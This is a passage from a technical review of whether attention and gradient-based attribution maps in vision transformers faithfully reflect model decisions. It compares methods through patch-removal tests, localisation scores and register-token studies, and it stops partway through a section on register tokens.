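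GAE may correct for token mixing less than its formula suggests. For two layers, the product expands to I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁, and only the last term traces information through an intermediate token. Chefer and colleagues observe that the gradient-weighted entries are typically small. The product of two such matrices is even smaller, so the map can be close to a plain sum of the class token's weighted attention over the layers.

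### The ImageNet removal tests

Chefer and colleagues tested their maps on the Base vision transformer, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each image, they computed a map for the predicted class, enlarged it to image size and masked pixels in order of relevance, starting from either the highest or the lowest. They recorded top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct, as they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels. The table gives the AUC in percent and includes the GAE result from the later paper.

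| Map | Least-important-first (higher is better) | Most-important-first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| LRP alone | 43.49 | 41.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 |
| Attention × relevance, all layers | 52.88 | 18.23 |
| Gradient × relevance, last layer only | 52.43 | 18.01 |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| GAE | 54.61 | 17.32 |

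Transformer Attribution beats raw attention by 8.6 points on one test and 7.0 on the other, but it beats rollout by only 1.1 and 3.0 points. Rollout combines the layers without using gradients, so combining the layers accounts for much of the improvement over raw attention.

Two partial versions of the method help separate the effects of its parts. Replacing the gradient with attention worsens the result by 1.3 points on the least-important-first test and 1.2 on the other, so the gradient helps modestly. Using only the last layer worsens the results by 1.7 and 1.0 points. That single weighted layer still does far better than raw attention from the same layer. Compared with rollout, which combines twelve unweighted layers, it does nearly as well on one test and better on the other.

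Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) seems unnecessary when the gradient is used. GAE is 0.45 points better than Transformer Attribution on one test and 0.29 worse on the other, and Chefer and colleagues also concluded that LRP can be left out.

Class gradients alone don't guarantee a good map either. Grad-CAM, designed for older image networks, uses them but does worse than raw attention on both tests. In its usual form, it averages the gradient over positions to get one weight per head, so it cannot separate supporting from opposing patches within a head, which may explain part of the gap.

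LRP alone has nearly equal scores in the two tests, differing by only 1.6 points. A random order has the same expected AUC in both tests, since reversing it gives another random order. The small difference therefore means that the top of the LRP ranking is hardly more important than the bottom.

Chefer and colleagues also computed the maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. Transformer Attribution improved to 55.04 and 16.04, while LRP hardly changed. The improvement is small because the two classes are the same whenever the model is right. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main object, so this test rarely reveals the advantage of a class-specific map.

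### Adding the change in the token vectors

An attention weight multiplies a vector, and the vector may be long or short. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, argued that GAE and its relatives neglect this, and proposed a method called TokenTM that weights each token by how much a block changes it. Write e for a token before the block and ẽ for the transformed version that the block adds through its residual connection. The weight of token j is

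wⱼ = (‖ẽⱼ‖ / ‖eⱼ‖) × exp(cos(eⱼ, ẽⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(eₖ, ẽₖ))

The first factor is the ratio of the two lengths. The second is larger when the transformed token points in a similar direction to the original. With W as the diagonal matrix of these weights, TokenTM uses

U = I + mean over heads of ((∇A)⁺ ⊙ A·W) for an attention block
U = I + W for a feed-forward block

and multiplies the matrices across the network, starting from the lengths of the input tokens. Unlike rollout and GAE, it therefore includes the feed-forward blocks.

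There are reasons to expect only a small gain. In the three-patch network, the gradient for an attention weight is already the patch's value, which depends on both the length and the direction of its value vector, so TokenTM partly counts the same information twice. Its cosine also compares a token with its earlier self rather than with the direction that raises the class score. The direction factors add up to 1 over all 197 tokens, so they shrink the attention term relative to the identity matrix.

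Wu and colleagues ran the two removal tests on DeiT, a vision transformer with nearly the same design as the original but a different training recipe. They used ImageNet and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Each cell gives the least-important-first score, then the most-important-first score.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
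| Raw attention | 58.46 / 47.17 | 37.23 / 28.62 | 48.70 / 25.44 |
| Attention rollout | 64.88 / 42.89 | 41.34 / 24.96 | 43.23 / 32.34 |
| LRP alone | 72.62 / 72.14 | 46.76 / 46.31 | 42.55 / 41.29 |
| Transformer Attribution | 67.65 / 43.64 | 44.65 / 24.99 | 57.48 / 19.00 |
| GAE | 71.67 / 37.77 | 52.14 / 17.52 | 57.53 / 15.88 |
| TokenTM | 74.90 / 37.14 | 54.78 / 16.07 | 58.12 / 15.75 |

TokenTM has the best score among these maps in every column, but on ImageNet it leads GAE by only 0.6 points on one test and 0.1 on the other. Transformer Attribution does not always beat rollout. On CIFAR-10 it is better at finding unimportant pixels but slightly worse at finding important ones, scoring 43.64 against rollout's 42.89, where lower is better. On CIFAR-100 the two are level at finding important pixels.

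The CIFAR-10 column also shows why one removal test is not enough. LRP scores 72.62, above GAE, when its lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, but removing its highest-ranked pixels first leaves almost the same accuracy, 72.14. Accuracy stays high in either order, so the 72.62 is weak evidence that LRP ranks pixels well.

Wu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of TokenTM on ImageNet, this time with the Base vision transformer. Applying the gradient-weighted formula at the input tokens, without combining layers, gave scores of 44.92 and 31.95. Combining the layers improved these to 55.25 and 16.98, and adding both token weights improved them to 55.42 and 16.18. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from combining the layers. But the starting point was weak, because Chefer and colleagues had found the last layer alone much more informative than a layer near the input.

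### Rollout's uneven record and a replication study

On ImageNet, rollout did clearly better than raw attention in Chefer and colleagues' test but clearly worse in Wu and colleagues' test, which was of the same kind. The obvious difference is the model. When Wu and colleagues tested the original vision transformer with a measure based on probability, rollout again did better than raw attention. This is consistent with the model affecting the ranking, though differences in code could also contribute.

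Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, give a reason to take the code seriously. They mainly aimed to replicate a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, which claimed that adding noise to an image and removing it with a generative model makes explanations more stable under attack (tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the classifier). As a check, they also repeated Chefer and colleagues' localisation test without an attack. This test turns each heatmap into a mask and measures its overlap with the labelled object and the background.

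Transformer Attribution's overlap score was 61.99, against a published 61.95. Rollout scored 55.42, the same as its published score, when Kurek and colleagues followed the original code, but 59.86 when they followed code from Hu and colleagues. That increase closed about two thirds of the gap with Transformer Attribution. Kurek and colleagues trace the change to how the two versions propagate relevance through linear layers, but rollout doesn't propagate relevance, so the cause remains unclear.

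With an attack, the two methods tied on overlap at 0.52, and pixel accuracy (the share of pixels on the correct side of the mask) was 0.73 for Transformer Attribution and 0.72 for rollout. The replication did not reproduce the clear ranking reported by Hu and colleagues, in which rollout was well behind. As Kurek and colleagues point out, the scores in that paper rise from one method to the next in equal steps, with almost no exceptions across three models and three data sets, and measured results are rarely so regular.

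These figures measure localisation, not faithfulness. Kurek and colleagues also ran removal tests on a random sample of 4,000 ImageNet images and found the same general trends as Hu and colleagues. They published those results only as curves, so the study supports the broad ordering of the methods but does not independently confirm Chefer and colleagues' removal scores.

### Images that contain two classes

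A class-specific map should have the largest advantage when an image contains objects from more than one class. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, tested this on PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs with two labelled classes. They set the 196 patches to zero one at a time and defined faithfulness as the least-important-first AUC minus the most-important-first AUC. A random order should score about zero.

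The paper's own method, BiCAM, is closely related to GAE. It multiplies the class token's attention to each patch by the product of the patch's value vector and the gradient at the attention output. By the chain rule, that product is the gradient with respect to the attention weight. BiCAM keeps negative results and adds up the last eight of the twelve layers rather than multiplying them. It also flattens the attention weights slightly before using them. AG-CAM, another method in the comparison, also weights attention by class gradients.

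| Map | Uses the class? | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | No | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Transformer Attribution | Yes | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AG-CAM | Yes | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | Yes | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

All three class-specific methods score higher on the two-class images than on ImageNet, while rollout's score falls by a third or more. On VOC, most of rollout's deficit comes from the test that removes important patches first, where its AUC is 0.714 compared with 0.469 for BiCAM. The patches that rollout ranks highest are therefore often not the ones that support the class in question.

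Rollout has this problem even when it locates both objects perfectly. Suppose a dog and a cat each cover 40 of the 196 patches, and each class score falls linearly to zero as its own patches are removed. With a class-specific map, the test removes the dog patches first when explaining "dog" and the cat patches first when explaining "cat". Each score then reaches zero after 40 removals, so the AUC is about 20/196, or 0.10.

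A map that ignores the class has to use the same removal order for both classes. Each removal lowers only one of the two scores, so their sum reaches zero after 80 removals whether the dog goes first, the cat goes first, or the two alternate. The average AUC is 40/196, or 0.20. The map also loses faithfulness when the least important patches are removed first, because it keeps cat patches while explaining the dog. The total loss across both tests is 0.20, the share of the image that one object covers.

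In Su and Luo's results, the gap between rollout and BiCAM grows from 0.11 on ImageNet to 0.31 on VOC. The loss from ignoring the class could plausibly explain this increase, but the comparison does not prove it, because the methods differ in other ways and the real scores do not fall linearly. Testing BiCAM with the wrong class, or with an average over classes, would be more direct.

The BiCAM results also show that settings that improve faithfulness can worsen localisation. Su and Luo chose the eight layers and the amount of flattening that gave the best overlap with labelled objects on VOC (0.370). Using all twelve layers raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475 but lowered the overlap to 0.284. More flattening raised faithfulness to 0.490 but lowered the overlap to 0.206.

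### Relevance carried by position

Relevance propagation has continued to develop separately from these attention-based maps. A 2024 method called AttnLRP improved the rules for attention and passes relevance all the way to the input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that it still loses some relevance there, because each token that enters the first layer is the sum of a patch vector E and a position vector P. AttnLRP credits only the patch. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance R(z) of the sum between the two, giving position

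R(P) = P × R(z) / (P + E + ε)

for each entry of the vectors, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If E is 3, P is 1 and the relevance is 0.8, the patch gets 0.6 and the position 0.2. The final map adds up the positive parts of both. In the small, medium and large versions of DeiT (Tiny, Small and Base), position carried about 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance.

The removal results on ImageNet are mixed. Each cell gives the AUC for AttnLRP and then for the version with position.

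| DeiT model | Least-important-first, predicted class | Most-important-first, predicted class | Most-important-first, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.19 / 54.97 | 10.78 / 9.92 | 8.03 / 9.24 |
| Small | 50.66 / 53.48 | 10.51 / 9.14 | 9.76 / 8.48 |
| Tiny | 43.83 / 50.13 | 2.80 / 3.58 | 2.50 / 3.21 |

Including position improved least-important-first removal for every model, by an average of 4 points. It made most-important-first removal worse in three of the six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. Bakish and colleagues observed that AttnLRP's maps concentrate on a few patches, while positional relevance spreads over the whole object. That could explain both results, because a broad map keeps more of the object in the image while the background is removed but ranks the most important patches less precisely.

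The removal method may also put the positional map at a disadvantage. Painting over a patch's pixels changes E but leaves P in place, so the network still receives the position vector. Dropping the whole token removes both. A map that includes positional relevance describes dropping a token better than painting over a patch, and might do better in a test that drops tokens.

### Should a gradient predict the removal of a patch?

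A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but removing a patch is a large one. Su and Luo acknowledge this limit, writing that BiCAM's negative values mark directions that lower the class score "under infinitesimal perturbations, rather than strict counterfactual absence".

Multiplying attention by the gradient is meant to bring attention maps closer to the results of removal tests. If the score were a linear function of an attention weight, reducing the weight from a to zero would lower the score by exactly a times the gradient. In the three-patch network, this holds when the experimenter sets a weight to zero after the softmax, but not when the experimenter masks the patch before the softmax, because the other weights then grow. The product for patch A is 0.06, which suggests slight support for the class, but masking A raises the score by 0.69.

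The failure has less to do with the gradient being local than with where one takes it. The derivative with respect to the scaled product qK^T/√d of patch i, before the softmax, is

aᵢ × (valueᵢ − score)

which is −0.28 for A, 0.43 for B and −0.16 for C. These have the same signs and the same order as the drops from masking, which were −0.69, 0.62 and −0.17. The exact drop is this derivative divided by 1 − aᵢ. For a patch with 60% of the attention the correction is large, but for one with a typical weight of 1/197 it is only half a percent. In a network this simple, a local gradient would predict the removal of a single ordinary patch very well. Transformer Attribution and GAE both take the gradient after the softmax, so they miss the growth of the other weights.

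Real networks add non-linear blocks and many layers, and removal tests remove far more than one patch. Chefer and colleagues computed each map once, on the intact image, and then measured accuracy with up to 90% of the pixels removed. With half the image missing, the attention weights and gradients may be quite different from those used to rank the pixels. Recomputing the map after each removal step would show how much of the remaining error comes from an outdated ranking and how much from the gradient itself.

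Experiments so far suggest that gradients carry some information about the effect of removing a patch, but not enough to replace removal tests. They improved Transformer Attribution by a little over one point on each ImageNet test, and they make it possible to explain one class at a time. They do not show how far the score will move when a patch is removed. When a BiCAM map marks a patch as strongly negative, it is worth covering that patch and running the model again, since the score may rise much less than the colour suggests, or even fall.

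## Masking the patches that score highest: opposite results in different models

In most of the removal tests on images so far, removing the patches that a map ranked highest did more damage than removing those it ranked lowest. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the opposite for one ranking in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. The classifier lost no accuracy when they masked more than half of each image starting with the highest-ranked patches, but its accuracy collapsed when they started with the lowest-ranked ones.

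Shi and colleagues rank patches by the similarity between each patch's vector and the class token, not by attention weights, so their result is not direct evidence about raw attention maps. The two measures are easy to confuse because both give a heatmap that relates the class token to the patches, and Shi and colleagues present theirs as an answer to where the class token "looks". Experiments that do use attention to choose patches mostly find that the chosen patches are useful.

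### The similarity-masking experiment

For a patch token p and the class token c, both taken after the last layer, the score is the cosine similarity

similarity = (p · c) / (‖p‖ × ‖c‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An attention weight instead depends on how well the class token's query matches a patch's key, and it sets how much of that patch's value vector the class token takes in.

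A patch's final vector can be very similar to the class token's even if the patch contributed nothing to the class token. If the classifier uses only the class token, the final patch vectors cannot affect the class score, because the last layer computes all its output vectors in parallel. High similarity shows that the two vectors contain similar information, which may have come from a third patch.

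Shi and colleagues used ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet with labels. They masked the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring patches in the input image and ran the model again. Masking the highest-scoring patches did not lower accuracy, even when 70% of all patches were masked, leaving 59 of 196, and it could raise accuracy by 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% lowered accuracy by up to 60 points.

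This is probably because high similarity marks background. When Shi and colleagues compared scores inside and outside the objects, object patches mostly scored low and background patches had the highest scores. Masking the highest-scoring patches first therefore removes grass, sky and walls and leaves the object in view. Similarity is presumably a worse measure of importance than a random order, but the reversed ranking would do well in both removal tests.

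The paper's main text does not give the fill value, and the fill may account for some of the 60-point loss. If both directions used the same value, the fill is very unlikely to explain the difference between them.

### Do background patches carry information about the object?

Shi and colleagues attribute the result to "lazy aggregation." An ImageNet label gives the object's class but not its position, and attention lets every patch take information from every other patch. Most patches in a typical photograph show background and hold little useful information themselves. In their account, the network spreads information about the object into these patches during training, and the class token then gathers it.

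This account claims that background tokens come to carry information about the object and that the class token depends on them for that information. The masking experiment doesn't test either claim very directly. Removing the high-scoring patches does no harm, which shows that the network can do without the background's pixels. Shi and colleagues treat this result as support for the view that the network relies on background. However, masking the pixels still leaves a token at each position, which later layers can fill with information about the object, so the result doesn't show whether the network depends on those tokens.

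Their further evidence mostly uses a localisation measure called Point-in-Box, the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the labelled object. Only images with one such box are counted. The label-trained ViT-B/16 scored 42.7%, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, an older type of network that combines neighbouring pixels step by step instead of using attention. Adding register tokens (extra learned tokens tied to no patch) did not improve the transformer's score, which was 41.5% with them.

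The chance that a random patch lands in the box roughly equals the box's share of the image area, so a score near 42% is hard to interpret without knowing that share. During training, the transformer's Point-in-Box score stayed between about 42% and 44% while its accuracy rose. Shi and colleagues conclude that object information spreads into the background from the beginning, but a flat score could also mean that the position of the top patch never had much to do with the object. The masking results are better evidence of a real preference for background, because they differ so much between the two masking directions.

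To test whether the number of background patches matters, Shi and colleagues trained a Base model with 28-pixel patches. Larger patches are more likely to overlap the object, so the proportion of background patches fell by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. But this test adds little support, because a random choice would also hit the object more often with fewer background patches. If the 10% means percentage points, chance alone would add about 10 points, more than the 8 measured. If it is a relative change, chance would still account for much of the rise.

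The second test is better because it keeps the patches the same size and limits how far information can travel. It uses windowed attention, in which a patch exchanges information only with others in the same small block, here with a window size of 4. Shi and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, ViT-Small.

| Layers with windowed attention | Accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
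| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

The change with windows in four layers is small enough to be chance variation in training, but the rise of almost 10 points with windows in every layer is substantial. This larger rise supports the first claim, that long-range attention makes background patches resemble the class token, but it does not show that the class token depends on those patches. To test that, an experimenter could leave the image intact and stop the class token from attending to background positions in the later layers. If accuracy fell sharply, that would mean the class token gets information about the object from the background tokens.

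### A class vector built from selected patches

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms the vector it classifies. It treats the D numbers in each patch token as a signal, smooths the signal by damping its high frequencies, and checks how much each number changes. Writing x for the original number and x̂ for the smoothed one,

stability = x̂ / (|x̂ − x| + ε)

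where ε again prevents division by zero. For each of the D positions in the vector, the method averages the original values from the K patches with the highest stability, and the resulting vector takes the place of the class token. The reasoning is that object patches vary less from one number to the next than background patches do. The numbers in a token have no natural order, so this can only work because the network trains with the smoothing in place and can adapt to it.

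| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| DINO (no labels) | 71.1 | 44.5 | 69.7 |
| CLIP (captions) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 50.1 |

These Point-in-Box scores (in percent) improve under all three kinds of training. Some of the improvement comes from the averaging itself, since a vector averaged from certain patches tends to resemble those patches.

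In a label-trained model with 49 large patches, averaging all the patches gave an accuracy of 64.3% and found the object in 15.3% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images. With K = 7, accuracy was 64.8% and the object was found in 32.1% of images. The network can therefore keep object information in a few patches without classifying any worse, so ordinary training spreads that information more widely than classification requires.

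The half-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence of an improvement. With K = 49, the method averages every patch, just as the plain average does, yet the two runs scored 64.9% and 64.3%.

The smoothing may not matter much either. In a caption-trained model, pooling the patches with attention gave a segmentation score of 10.7 on PASCAL VOC. Taking the largest value at each position raised the score to 71.9, and the best version of LaSt-ViT reached 75.9, so most of the gain came from selecting values instead of blending all the patches.

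### Classifying only the patches that attention selects

Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found that accuracy hardly changed when they masked up to half of the tokens, starting with the least attended. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe this result as background to their own experiment in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*. On its own, the result is weak evidence that attention picks out useful patches, because a network may tolerate losing half its patches in any order, as Covert and colleagues' high scores for random removal suggest.

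Dallain and colleagues included a random control. They modelled their method on saccades, the quick eye movements that bring one part of a scene after another into sharp view. A DINO vision transformer first processes the whole image, and they take the class token's attention in the last layer, using the maximum over heads instead of the average. They keep a square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 patches around the patch with the highest attention, suppress that area of the map, and repeat the process at the next peak until they have ten squares. After each step, the network classifies the image using only the squares chosen so far.

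The classifier is a linear layer that DINO's developers trained on ImageNet labels, using the class token from the last four layers. The network processes only the chosen patches in a second pass, so it can't use information their tokens gathered from the rest of the image during the first. The test therefore measures how useful the visible patches are, which the similarity between final vectors cannot show.

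On the ImageNet validation set, accuracy rose much faster with attention-guided squares than with random ones, especially over the first few steps. The attention-guided squares did this while revealing fewer patches, because they overlapped more. Most of the full-image accuracy returned with less than half of the pixels visible, but recovering the rest took nearly the whole image.

| Study | Model and training | Patches kept | Accuracy compared with the full image |
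|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | ViT-B/16, labels | 30% to 50%, lowest similarity | No loss, up to 1.2 points higher |
| Shi and colleagues | ViT-B/16, labels | 30%, highest similarity | Up to 60 points lower |
| Naseer and colleagues | Vision transformers | 50%, highest attention | Nearly unchanged |
| Dallain and colleagues | DINO without labels, plus a linear classifier | Under 50%, squares at attention peaks | Most of it recovered |
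| Dallain and colleagues | The same | Nearly all | Close to the full-image level |

Random squares are a fairly easy control to beat, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Dallain and colleagues therefore also cropped a single 48 × 48 square (2.1% of the area) from larger images and gave it to a separate ResNet-50 classifier. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the crop at DINO's attention peak gave higher accuracy than a random crop, a central crop, or crops chosen by two models of human gaze. This suggests that the patches DINO attends to most are informative in general, not just to DINO.

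The usefulness of attention depended on the layer. Squares chosen from the first layer's map did worse than random ones, those from the second layer's map did better, and results improved sharply after the third layer. Raw attention worked best in the first layer in Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, but that advantage does not carry over to these images.

If an image counts as correct when the network gets it right at any of the ten steps, the total exceeds the full-image accuracy. This is less surprising given that the network has ten chances per image, and many of the images it recognized only from partial views were correct at just a few steps. Dallain and colleagues suggest that unhelpful regions may dilute the evidence in the full image. That could also explain the 1.2-point gain in the similarity experiment, although neither result establishes it.

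### Is the difference due to the score or the training?

The two experiments differ in the score used to rank patches, the training objective and the method of removing patches. The difference in scores is probably the main reason for their opposite results.

In Chefer and colleagues' tests on a label-trained Base model, removing the most attended pixels first did far more damage than removing the least attended first. Attention thus ranked the pixels in the right direction, whereas similarity ranked them backwards in a model with the same design and the same general kind of training. In the DINO transformer, which was trained without labels, the most similar patch fell inside the object's box in only about 45% of images, hardly more often than in the label-trained model.

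This comparison is indirect because the models came from different training runs and the masked patches may have been filled differently. A single top patch can also be an outlier. When Shi and colleagues used similarity to draw whole masks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a small DINO model scored 47.7 and a label-trained one 29.5, so the training objective does affect the map as a whole. Ranking one model's patches by each score and removing them in the same way would show how much each factor matters.

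### Object-shaped maps and the training objective

Caron and colleagues' overlap scores of 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a model trained with labels are still the usual evidence that DINO's maps trace objects well. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes DINO's training procedure.

DINO trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" of the same design, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives two large crops of a photograph, while the student also receives several small ones and has to produce a matching output from each. This favours information that many crops share, which in ImageNet is often the main object. That plausibly explains the object-shaped maps, though the training procedure alone doesn't prove it.

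The overlap scores measure only localisation, because Caron and colleagues removed nothing from the images. The scores also come from the best head, which one can identify only by first comparing the heads with the outlines.

Two classifiers could share the same frozen DINO network, one that identifies the animal in a photograph and one that labels the scene as indoor or outdoor. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the attention map would be the same for both because it comes from the shared network. Removing the dog would probably change the first classifier's answer, while removing the lawn might change the second's. The map overlaps the dog equally well in both cases, so its overlap score cannot show which patches matter to either classifier. The saccade experiment provides evidence of causal importance, but only for the ImageNet classifier that Dallain and colleagues used.

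Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, compared the attention maps of four publicly available Large models. They averaged the class token's last-layer attention over heads, marked every patch above the mean as object, and measured the percentage overlap with human-drawn outlines. DINOv2 is a later version of DINO.

| Model | Training | ImageNet images | PASCAL VOC |
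|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | Labels | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Images only | 53.7 | 55.5 |

The order agrees with the earlier finding that training without labels gives better outlines, but the models differed in more than their training objective. DeiT III was trained on ImageNet, while DINOv2 was trained on a much larger image collection and used slightly smaller patches. When Nozawa and colleagues trained DINOv2 with registers from scratch on ImageNet alone, with 16-pixel patches, its ImageNet overlap was 63.7, which is 10 points above the public version with the same basic objective. That gap is larger than the one between DINOv2 and CLIP, so data and patch size may matter as much as whether a model trains with captions or on images alone.

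Nozawa and colleagues also added two training losses that push different heads towards different regions. In one, the student keeps only the heads that attend most to a chosen box, and its output has to match the teacher's output for a crop of that box. In the other, the student uses heads that attend outside the box, and its output has to match the teacher's output for the image with the box masked. With both losses, the overlap between the maps and the objects rose from 63.7 to 67.3, but the accuracy of a linear classifier on the class token fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8%.

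### Supervising the map with object masks

If human outlines are available, a network can also learn to match them directly. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, added such a term to ordinary classifier training. With α as a heatmap's average value inside the object's outline and β as its average outside, the loss is

loss = classification loss + λ(β − α)

They set λ to 1, so the network lowers its loss by raising the map inside the object and lowering it outside.

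Hundal and colleagues call this heatmap the model's attention, but it is a gradient-based Grad-CAM map, not the class token's attention. In a vision transformer, they compute it from the patch tokens and leave out the class token. Their results therefore don't show what would happen if the network learned to match its attention weights to the outlines.

Hundal and colleagues trained six kinds of network, including one standard vision transformer, on breast ultrasound, pet and flower images, then ran removal and insertion tests with zero as the fill value. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL lowered the removal AUC by 13.6% and raised the insertion AUC by 6.4%. Both changes are what a better map would produce. Greater overall confidence could not produce both, because it would raise both curves.

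The paper puts more emphasis on a larger improvement, 39% for removal and 35.3% for insertion, over networks that had learned to match rough object regions taken from CLIP and produced poor maps. All these AUC figures combine results from the six networks and three data sets, so the effect on the vision transformer alone may be quite different.

Localisation improved far more than the removal scores did. After CAMAL training, the vision transformer's overlap with the outlines rose from 4.2% to 44.0% on ultrasound images, from 7.9% to 79.9% on pets and from 5.6% to 80.8% on flowers. The other five networks also had much higher overlaps. Evidently, a map can go from missing the object to covering most of it with only modest changes in the removal and insertion scores.

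CAMAL changes the network as well as the map, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The network may have come to depend more on the object, or its map may have become better at showing an existing dependence. Removing patches from both networks in the same fixed order, such as everything inside the human outline first, would help distinguish these explanations. If the CAMAL network still lost confidence faster, the training would have changed which parts of the image it uses.

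## Register tokens and the residual path: clean attention maps that miss the source of the output

Register tokens make a vision transformer's attention map look cleaner, but they also let information reach the output without appearing in the map. The network can store information about the whole image in these extra tokens, and when the class token gets it from there, the heatmap doesn't highlight any patch. The class token's residual connection can also carry information that the map doesn't show, even in models without registers.

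### High-norm tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that DINOv2 and several models trained with labels or captions gave very high attention to a few isolated patches, often in plain background. The original DINO's attention maps had no such bright spots. In the giant DINOv2 model, the tokens at these positions had unusually large norms (vector lengths). Most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150.

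The high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They formed mostly at patches that closely resembled their neighbours. To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models that took a single token as input.

| Task for the linear model | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
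|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| Classify ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Classify aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Classify cars (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens hold less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens, and more about the whole image. The ImageNet gap is small, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the test in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and found a larger one, with 50.0% for ordinary tokens and 68.3% for high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognize patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

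A bright spot on the sky in the attention map may mean that the class token receives image-wide information stored at that position. The sky itself may have contributed almost nothing, in which case painting over it would barely change the output.

Brightness can also overstate how much such a token adds. In OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the spots in maps made from the queries and keys but not in maps made from the values. They suggest that the value matrix filters out whatever makes these tokens unusual. If so, the class token would attend to them strongly but receive little of their unusual content.

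### What registers fixed

The network was already using patch tokens for storage, so Darcet and colleagues gave it separate learned tokens for this, called registers, which they added next to the patch tokens before the first layer and discarded at the output. Models trained this way no longer had high-norm patch tokens, and in DINOv2 the registers had the high norms instead. The register had evidently taken over the same role, since a linear classifier on the aircraft photographs reached 71.1% accuracy from the register in a model with one, compared with 73.3% from a high-norm patch token in a model without registers.

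One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though Darcet and colleagues normally used four. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. LOST, an object-finding method that uses the model's internal features, located the object in 55.4% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%. These results measure accuracy and localisation, not whether the cleaner attention maps are also more faithful.

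High norms also do not reliably identify a bad map. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in the Large DINOv2 model's attention maps at positions where the token norms were ordinary. Small models can have high-norm tokens too. The Base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as the much larger Huge version, and *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* found them in a small model trained with labels.

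### Splitting the output into two parts

Lappe and Giese tested whether the cleaner maps account for the class token's output. With registers in the sequence, the last layer's attention output is

o = Σ_patches aᵢvᵢ + Σ_registers aⱼvⱼ

The heatmap shows the weights in the first sum, the patch part, but not those in the second, the register part. If the patch integration assumption holds, the patch part alone should be close to the full output. Lappe and Giese computed each part by zeroing the last layer's attention to the other kind of token. They left the residual connection out of this comparison and studied it separately.

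They compared the parts with the full output using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. Let X have one row per image holding the full output, and let Y hold the patch part or the register part in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) × tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. XXᵀ is a table with one entry for every pair of images, the dot product of their outputs, so it records which images the model treats as similar. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such tables. It equals 1 when they show the same pattern of similarities and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common.

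Suppose we have four photographs: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors. The register part of the output encodes the animal in the first coordinate, as 2 for a dog and −2 for a cat. The patch part encodes the place in the second, as 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The full outputs are then (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The register part has a CKA of 0.97 with the full output, and the patch part has a CKA of 0.24. An attention map for this network could correctly show which patches distinguish indoors from outdoors, but a classifier that separates dogs from cats would use none of that information.

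### Results by model size

Lappe and Giese tested the four public DINOv2 models with registers on photographs from COCO. They reported the size comparison in charts, so the table gives only the direction of the results.

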